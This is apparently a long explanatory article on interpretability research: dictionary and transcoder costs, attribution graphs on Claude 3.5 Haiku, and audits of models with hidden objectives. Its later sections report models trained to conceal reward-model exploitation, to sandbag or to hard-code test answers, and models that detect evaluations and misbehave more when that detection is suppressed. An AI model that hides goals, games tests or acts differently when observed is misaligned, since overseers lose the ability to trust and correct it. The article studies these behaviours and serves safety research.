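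Memory is also a practical obstacle. An SAE of the size in the table has 550 billion weights. Ordinary training at 32-bit precision stores about 16 bytes per weight, including the values used to adjust it, for a total of 8.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 110 of them just to hold the SAE, and the run would then last nine days. OpenAI split its largest SAE into 512 parts for similar reasons, and its researchers report that a simple implementation could have been ten times slower.

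The estimate leaves out several other costs:

- Somebody has to run the language model to produce the activations. For Llama 2, running the lower half of the network over 10 billion tokens would add about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 2%. For a model with a trillion parameters in use at once, it would add 30%.
- Researchers train many smaller SAEs to find good settings, and some large runs fail.
- The figure covers one place in one layer. Gemma Scope covered more than 200 places.
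- Salaries probably cost more than the processors. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* has nine authors, and paying nine researchers for even a few months would cost well over $69,000.

Training a frontier model costs far more than training a very large SAE. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1, in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1,100 times the estimate for the dictionary. At $3 an hour per GPU, renting the hardware would cost about $76 million. A very large SAE would add about 0.1% to that cost. However, Anthropic expected that finding every feature in every layer of Sonnet would cost more than training Sonnet itself.

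Employing a junior researcher for a year costs a university group roughly $69,000. The group might find that much in a grant once, but it would have trouble paying for failed attempts, and it would need to use 110 processors simultaneously. A start-up with a few million dollars could afford the run and several repeats.

But a smaller dictionary takes much less compute. Anthropic's smallest had about a million features, including some that the researchers could interpret. With the same D and T, training a dictionary of that size takes about 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, and it fits in the memory of one server with eight H100s. Including running Llama 2, the work would take about six days and cost about $3,600. A university group could have paid for that in early 2024, but it would have lacked settings already tested at that scale and software for handling 164 terabytes of activations. Compute was a barrier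 to training the largest dictionaries and complete sets like Gemma Scope, but much less of a barrier to showing that the method works on a large model.

### Models trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model's features from mixing during training, rather than separate them afterward. Nearly every weight in an ordinary transformer is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to a great many others. In this OpenAI project, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places.

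The models were small and learned only to write Python code. The team gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible without losing the ability to do it. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

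One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections.

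Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. This is stronger evidence than a neat diagram because they used their explanation to predict an error they had not yet seen, and the prediction also held for ordinary models of similar ability, which had not been trained to be readable.

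The researchers trained the networks themselves, so none of this required access to the inside of a frontier model. They published the weights, the circuits and the code for viewing them. But they used two proprietary models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, to write the training text, which was 35 billion tokens of Python. They made part of it simple and repetitive, hoping that clear circuits would appear in smaller models, but didn't test whether this made a difference.

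Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save them almost no work. Better software might narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues believe that sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They conclude that their method is not a practical way to explain a whole frontier model, or to build a readable one from scratch.

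They suggest two ways to get part of the benefit. The first is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small networks that translate between their activations, and to cover only a narrow but important subject such as deception. In early tests on a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. The second is to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in frontier models. If that took 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's original training compute, the low end would be slightly less than the compute used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model and the high end about nine times as much, although newer training methods can reach GPT-3's ability with less compute.

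## March 2025: attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that maps how features in one layer of a model give rise to features in later layers, for one prompt at a time. Neither a dictionary nor steering reveals these connections, so an ordinary model is harder to trace than OpenAI's sparse models, which the researchers trained to have readable circuits. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it called its lightweight production model. Much of the method came from work on small models that anyone could download.

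### Circuits in small models

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which Casper had held up as more practical than Anthropic's study, also traced circuits made of features. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders at three places in every layer of Pythia-70M and looked for the features behind particular behaviours, including subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do" because the subject is the athlete, not the managers.

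To measure a feature's importance, the researchers replaced its value with the one from a second sentence with a plural subject, much as Cunningham and colleagues had done, and recorded how far the model's preference between the two verbs moved. They estimated these effects from gradients, a shortcut that Templeton and colleagues also used on Sonnet. The autoencoders failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance, which stayed in the circuit as extra nodes that nobody could interpret.

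Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The researchers labelled a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. In one path, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In another, features that detect the clause boundary help carry the same information to the end of the clause. The circuit is easy to follow but accounts for only 21% of the model's performance on the task.

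The gender-bias test used a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person reviewed the features the classifier relied on and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Marks and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to using the method on larger models was training the autoencoders.

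A second obstacle was the MLP in each layer. An autoencoder can find features before and after an MLP, but thousands of neurons lie between them, and the link between two features changes with the text. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence without knowing whether English surnames would do the same.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) got round this by replacing the MLP. A transcoder reads the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, using a wide set of features of which few are active at once. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is then

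zᵢ × (**d**ᵢ · **e**ⱼ)

where zᵢ is how active feature i is, **d**ᵢ is the direction it writes and **e**ⱼ is the direction that feature j detects. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The part in brackets is a fixed number that anyone can calculate from the transcoders' weights, so it describes the connection on every input.

Dunefsky and colleagues similarly calculated which tokens would most strongly activate one feature in GPT-2. The list included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so without looking at any text that activated the feature, they could guess that it responds to Polish surnames. They also judged features without knowing which type each was, and found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters.

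### Replacing the MLP layers

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of Anthropic's method as essentially the same as that of Dunefsky and colleagues. Anthropic's main change was to the transcoder. Models often repeat a feature in layer after layer, perhaps because each layer adds to the residual stream and would otherwise drown out the earlier signal. With one transcoder per layer, every repetition appears as a separate feature. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb's, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain consisting entirely of Copenhagen features.

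A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) avoids such chains by letting a feature read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With the layer's number in brackets, it computes

**a**(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) **x**(ℓ))

**ŷ**(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) **a**(1) + D(2→ℓ) **a**(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) **a**(ℓ)

The first line gives the values of the features that read the residual stream **x** at layer ℓ, where E is the encoder matrix and JumpReLU is the threshold function that Gemma Scope also used. The second line reconstructs the output of layer ℓ's MLP from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. D(1→ℓ) contains the directions in which layer 1's features write to layer ℓ.

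Training minimises the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty of λ tanh(c‖**d**ᵢ‖aᵢ) for each feature. Here **d**ᵢ concatenates the vectors that feature i writes, and the researchers choose λ and c. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly on, further increases in its activation aᵢ add almost nothing to the penalty. This limits the shrinkage that affected Anthropic's earlier autoencoders.

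The matrices D make a CLT large. In a model with L layers, the features of layer 1 need L matrices, those of layer 2 need L − 1, and so on, for a total of L(L + 1)/2. A 16-layer model needs 136, whereas separate transcoders for each layer would need 16. A 32-layer model needs 528, so doubling the depth nearly quadruples the total size of these matrices if the number of features per layer stays the same.

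Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on two of its own models, a small 18-layer research model and Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an average error of 21.7%.

A perfect CLT could replace all the MLPs without changing the model's output. When Anthropic made this replacement in the research model, the top next-token prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases, where the original model's confidence was above 80%.

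### From features to a graph

Half is not good enough for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers adjust the substitute to fit each prompt. They build an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the output, in seven steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace each MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction, and add an error term, the difference between the two, so that the total is exactly right.
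3. Freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the normalisation factors, which rescale the activations. Both keep the values they had in the original run.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature on every later feature and on the output.
5. Prune the parts that have little influence on the output.
6. Group related features by hand into what the researchers call supernodes.
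7. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the results match the graph.

The third step makes the calculation in the fourth simple. With attention and normalisation frozen, all that remains between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition. The effect of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × Σ **d**ₛ(ℓ) · J(ℓ)**e**ₜ

Here aₛ is the value of feature s, and **d**ₛ(ℓ) is the direction it writes to layer ℓ. J(ℓ) is a matrix that carries the direction that feature t detects back to layer ℓ through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before that of t. If aₛ is 4 and the sum is 0.5, s adds 2 to the input of t. The effects from all earlier features, tokens and error terms add up to the total input of t.

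A short prompt can produce millions of these connections. To prune them, the researchers make all effects positive and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If node A supplies half of node B's input, and B supplies 40% of the output's input, the path from A through B to the output has a strength of 0.2. A node's overall influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. The researchers keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. This removes about 90% of the nodes, though tens of thousands of connections often remain.

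The error terms guarantee the exact match in the second step on that one prompt, so the match is not evidence that the CLT works as the original model does. That evidence has to come from the interventions, and even these are partly circular, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost mathematically guaranteed to agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is whether the predicted knock-on effects also appear, and above all whether the output changes as expected.

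To check the graphs more generally, the researchers switched off each feature in turn in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence on later features shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the frozen substitute. The two models' responses had much the same direction one layer later but diverged over the following layers.

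### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their introductory example is a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could have worked out the state first, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

The graph contains features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital. These and the Texas features then activate features that promote the word "Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

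To test the two-step route, the researchers forced each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

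The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the corresponding features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Since they had changed only the state features and the prompt still said Dallas, this is strong evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step. Similar swaps worked with other places, although places that weren't American states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

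Templeton and colleagues had traced a similar chain, from Kobe Bryant to Sacramento, in Sonnet a year earlier. They could rank the features at one layer by importance but couldn't show which ones activated which. The CLT supplies those connections, though some may be wrong. A CLT feature can write to any later layer, and the penalty favours using fewer features, so training may reward the CLT for representing two steps as one. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is therefore harder to trust than the route through Texas, which the swap confirms.

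### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku represented possible rhymes for the second line of a couplet before writing any of that line. They had expected it to write most of the line before selecting a rhyme, because language models write one token at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to features active at the line break, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

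When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku rewrote the line to end in "habit". By also switching on a feature for "green" taken from another poem, they could make the line end in "green" instead. The same intervention at any other token had no effect on the last word.

Haiku also used the planned word to choose the words leading up to it. In the attribution graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for making comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit".

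The researchers switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and report that Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One of the lines they print as successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the CLT missed the features in the rest or Haiku doesn't always plan, so the experiments show that Haiku can plan a rhyme but don't establish how often it does.

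### How the model adds and how it says it adds

Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, and its graph shows two parallel calculations, one estimating the size of the answer and the other finding its last digit. In the first, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit together give 95.

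The last-digit features work like entries in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. Before its threshold, a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. For any such feature f,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. So no feature can recognise all the pairs that add up to 5, and only those, in one step. The model first has to recognise particular pairs of digits and then combine the results.

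When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the feature for the 9 in 59 gave 91, which didn't fit this pattern, since 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Suppressing the features for approximate size didn't change the last-digit calculation.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation had the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Haiku learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add separately, so its explanation need not match its method. Nobody could have established the mismatch from the explanation alone, because it describes a valid method that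 gives the correct answer.

The same addition features appear in text that doesn't ask for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict the year, 1995. It does this partly with the feature for adding 6 and 9, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

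### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The graphs' most basic limit is that they don't explain attention. They show what information an attention head moves between tokens, but not why it attends to one token rather than another. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with three dates to choose from, Haiku correctly picks option B. The graph traces this choice to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers had to investigate further to find three features that seem to mark the correct answer, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. This gap results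 from the method's main simplification, which is to freeze attention so that effects are easy to calculate.

Error terms hide other parts of the computation. They can influence later features, but the graph can't show what caused them. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. A safety investigator might most want to trace how a model processes unusual text of this kind.

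The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and they are on by default when a user asks a question. Names it recognises, such as Michael Jordan, switch them off. To find this out, the researchers had to compare prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they switched on the features for known names in the Batkin prompt, Haiku made up a sport for him.

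Grouping features by hand leaves room for judgement. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all 12. A diagram box labelled with a single word may therefore stand for several narrower features that a person has grouped together. In their interventions, the researchers often had to push features well beyond their normal values, as in earlier steering experiments, and they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect for each test. The interventions therefore confirm the broad outline of a circuit better than its details.

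The shorter paths in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can misrepresent how the model computes its answer. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, while the CLT reduced this to features in the first layer. The CLT's graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model builds up the answer gradually. Making the CLT larger did not clearly help, since Ameisen and colleagues found signs that faithfulness got slightly worse with size.

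### What a cross-layer transcoder costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train CLTs for two open-weight models. Their figures agree with a simple calculation. If F features are spread evenly over L layers, each has one direction to detect and on average (L + 1)/2 directions to write. With D numbers per direction, T training tokens and six FLOP per weight per token, the total is

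C ≈ 3 × F × D × (L + 3) × T

For the smaller Gemma 2, with 26 layers and a width of 2,304, this gives 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to the published 3.8 × 10²⁰. The table adds the cost at the earlier illustrative price of $3 an hour. The last row is a guess, because Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size. That row scales up the estimate for the larger Gemma to the 30 million features and 16 billion tokens that Anthropic used.

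| Model | Features | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | H100 hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | $630 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | $11,500 |
| Haiku, if it had the depth and width of the larger Gemma | 30 million | 16 billion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 123,000 | $370,000 |

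If Haiku instead had the depth and width of the largest Llama 2, the last figure would be about $1.6 million. Either way, Anthropic's largest CLT probably cost several times as much as the estimate for its 34-million-feature autoencoder, which read from only one layer. A university group could easily afford the cost in the first row and perhaps the one in the second.

These figures cover one successful run and exclude staff, failed attempts and the collection of activations from every layer. Both papers list the same 27 authors. Anthropic also had to build an interface for exploring the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues count this interface among their most important contributions. They say a trained person using it can usually work out the overall picture for a prompt in an hour or two, when the method works.

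A group without the compute to train a CLT could use a separate transcoder for each layer, or even plain neurons, which Ameisen and colleagues suggest would also yield useful graphs. In their tests, CLTs matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders for the same compute, and both did much better than neurons. The title of a later paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), suggests a more favourable view of neurons. If a few neurons are enough to explain a behaviour, researchers could trace circuits without training a dictionary first.

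### The method outside Anthropic

Anthropic published its equations, advice on training and the code for its graph viewer, but not its software for training CLTs. Later in 2025, Hanna and others released circuit-tracer, an open-source tool that takes a model and transcoders that have already been trained, computes a graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user change features to test it. Users can also explore graphs for selected models on Neuronpedia's website without running any software.

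Neuronpedia also hosts a joint review of the field by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, the interpretability start-up Goodfire, and Decode, the group behind the website. They had worked together to replicate and extend the research on attribution graphs. Competitors could do this together because the models they studied were open-weight, whereas Google DeepMind's staff couldn't have checked a graph of Haiku.

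Academic groups have used circuit-tracer and tried to make it easier to apply. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses it to study how models handle several languages. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group related features automatically. Anthropic's researchers had tried to do this but had not found a method that covered all their cases.

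Training the CLT remained the hard part. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), mostly at universities and research institutes in Germany and Canada, released *CLT-Forge*, a library for training CLTs. They trained one on Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with 16 layers and about a billion parameters. The CLT had 65,536 features per layer, or about a million in all. Training took 17 hours on one server with eight H100s, which would cost about $400 at $3 an hour for each H100.

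With a width of 2,048, this CLT has about 20 billion weights, many times more than the model it explains. Draye and colleagues divided the features among the processors, as Anthropic had done, and compressed the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They believe theirs is the first open-source implementation to train a CLT on a model of this size, although they cite an earlier EleutherAI library for large-scale CLT training. They report that their results match those of existing closed-source CLTs, but still describe CLTs as expensive to train and analyse.

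Other groups have extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for models that process both images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) does so for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images. Both use transcoders that each cover a single layer, which avoids the growth in computing requirements with depth.

### Which findings recur

Researchers had already found several of Haiku's mechanisms in other models, often with different methods. Lindsey and colleagues cite much of this work.

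| Finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Evidence from other models |
|---|---|
| Two-step recall (Dallas, Texas, Austin) | Earlier studies found it too, though not in every case |
| Addition by several rough methods at once | Nikankin and colleagues found this by studying neurons; Anthropic's 18-layer model has similar but less precise features |
| Features shared between languages | Many earlier studies found them; Anthropic's smaller model shares fewer than Haiku does |
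| Known names switch off the refusal to answer | Ferrando and colleagues had found features for known and unknown names with SAEs; the circuit connecting them was new |
| Planning a rhyme before writing the line | Earlier work found no planning in small models and tentative signs of more looking ahead in larger ones |
| Explaining addition by a method the model didn't use | Anthropic demonstrated this only on Haiku |

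The last finding would probably be easy to reproduce, because researchers already knew that other models add in this way and would only need to ask one of them how it got its answer. Anthropic's papers don't compare Claude with other models on this point, which is weak evidence that the mismatch is unique to Claude.

Rhyme planning is a better candidate for a result that researchers can't get from small models, since a model that doesn't plan has no planning circuit to find. Hanna and Ameisen have since used CLTs to study it under a stricter definition, which *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* summarises as requiring features that represent the word before the model writes it and help cause the model to write it. A suitable model need not be proprietary, however. Meta had released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 three months before Haiku came out, but looking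 for planning in it with this method would have required first training a CLT for its 126 layers.

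## 2025 and 2026: laboratories examine the models they release

A company deciding whether to release a model has to examine that model, not an open-weight substitute. In 2025 Anthropic began to include interpretability in the safety checks on its new models. Earlier that year, its researchers had tested whether auditors could find a problem planted in a model.

### A hidden goal and four teams

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the closest this field has come to an experiment on access. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams who knew nothing about its training to find out what was wrong with it.

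The goal concerned reward models, networks that companies use during training to score a chat model's answers. Reward models have biases, and a chat model can learn to exploit them. The researchers trained their chat model to treat a list of such biases as real, including preferences for recipes containing chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. When a user asked for a banana bread recipe, the model tended to add chocolate.

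Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only prompt the model, without access to the training data, and failed. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of that data, which makes it hard to say how much the SAEs contributed. The data included documents describing the biases, so a team that found the right documents could read about the biases without looking inside the model.

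Four teams are too few to show how much access to a model's internals matters. The losing team lacked both the internals and the data, so nobody can tell which it needed more. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skill or worse luck, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the team with the least access. The same people can't repeat the game because they now know the answer.

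### Fifty-six models anyone can download

Researchers have since built repeatable versions of the game. Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, using the same model. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in that game.

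Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them in research programmes outside Anthropic's permanent staff, then made a much larger set of models to audit. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour to some copies through example conversations and to others through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the copies not to confess. They released all 56 resulting models (14 × 2 × 2).

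The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's activations. In that tool, a helper model wrote varied text openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, without the markers that divide a chat into turns. A model that does not disclose its training in conversation may still reveal it in these continuations. Two other tools that used a helper model to write prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

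Tools that read or changed activations did less well. Their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of tools that use activations | Plain-text completion with a helper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | 82.6% |
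| Conversations | Weaker | Roughly no change | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | At most 2.1 points better than chat alone |

SAEs helped in a few cases. One model argued against regulating AI, but only when a user mentioned specific legislation. The agent exposed this in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 when guided by SAE features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the black-box tools exposed it in 15.

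Sometimes the agent failed to use good evidence. One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for this kind of cheating. A more capable investigator might have done better with the same features, so the scores partly measure how well Haiku 4.5 uses its tools. The researchers also warn that behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

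Interpretability has worked better in simpler experiments. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes open models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers looked for the word with the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into next-token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. While one model gave hints about "smile", the probability of that word peaked at around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

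*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests whether an auditor who sees a model's prompts and replies is better at uncovering its secret when also given information from its activations. This information significantly improved the auditor's success in most settings, and lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of SAE features. The advantage was smaller when the auditor asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without recalling the secret, which leaves little in its activations to find. According to the paper, training had also biased the activations of a secret-word model towards its secret, making these methods unrealistically effective.

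On this evidence, access to activations helps an auditor if the model is using the hidden information when the activations are read, but well-chosen prompts often work as well or better. None of these comparisons needed the weights of a commercial model, though Sheshadri and colleagues used a private version of Claude Sonnet, trained without the usual refusals, to write example conversations. Their best black-box tools need more than an ordinary chat window because the agent has to control the raw text the model receives, which a company can refuse to allow.

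### Interpretability in release documents

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, was the first in which the company used tools from mechanistic interpretability. Among other things, the company used them to study whether the model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

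Anthropic tested models with scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from these scenarios because the model so often said it recognised them as tests. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised some tests without saying so, which nobody can check by reading its replies.

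Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that researchers examined the model's activations and found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger over training. These features were active when Sonnet read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them by steering, Sonnet said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Balancing rigor and utility* reports that one misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%.

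The rise to 8% suggests that the original 0% partly reflected Sonnet's recognition of the test, which is useful to know before a release. But steering can cause unrelated changes, as it did in Anthropic's earlier work on social bias, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use.

Anthropic repeated this kind of analysis on later models. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5 has one section on suppressing representations of being tested and another on monitoring features while the model left out information it should have mentioned. In the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest, but the company considered the trend worth watching closely.

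The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a wider range of methods, according to an unofficial summary, *White-Box Interpretability*. The researchers found directions for emotions by comparing activations on stories about characters who felt those emotions. Steering Mythos towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering it towards negative ones reduced them. A researcher would probably have predicted the opposite from the directions' names.

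The researchers also trained an earlier version of Mythos to take the activations at one token and describe them in words. These descriptions can capture ideas that no single feature represents, but the describing model may make things up. The researchers therefore looked for concepts that appeared in its descriptions at several positions in the text, and treated those as solid evidence. Building this tool required the right to fine-tune a frontier model and read its activations, and readers of the card cannot repeat the analysis on Mythos.

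### A lens for unspoken words

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the main subject of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which borrows an idea from neuroscience. People are unaware of most of what their brains do. In the paper's example, readers are unaware of the circuits that adjust their posture, but they are aware of a plan about where to go shopping. Global workspace theory explains the difference by proposing that the brain broadcasts a small selection of information to many specialised processes at once. People can report that information and reason with it.

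In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude has something that works like a global workspace. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4.5, checked the main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, improves on the logit lens. A middle layer may represent a concept differently from the last layer, so the researchers first calculate how to translate between the two. For layer ℓ, the translation is the matrix

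J(ℓ) = average of ∂**h**(final, t′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, t)

Here **h**(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ for token t, and **h**(final, t′) is the residual stream at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first would alter the second. Averaging over tokens and 1,000 prompts removes whatever is peculiar to one text. To read an activation, the researchers calculate

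softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) **h**(ℓ, t)))

where norm rescales the numbers, W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If J(ℓ) changed nothing, this would be the logit lens.

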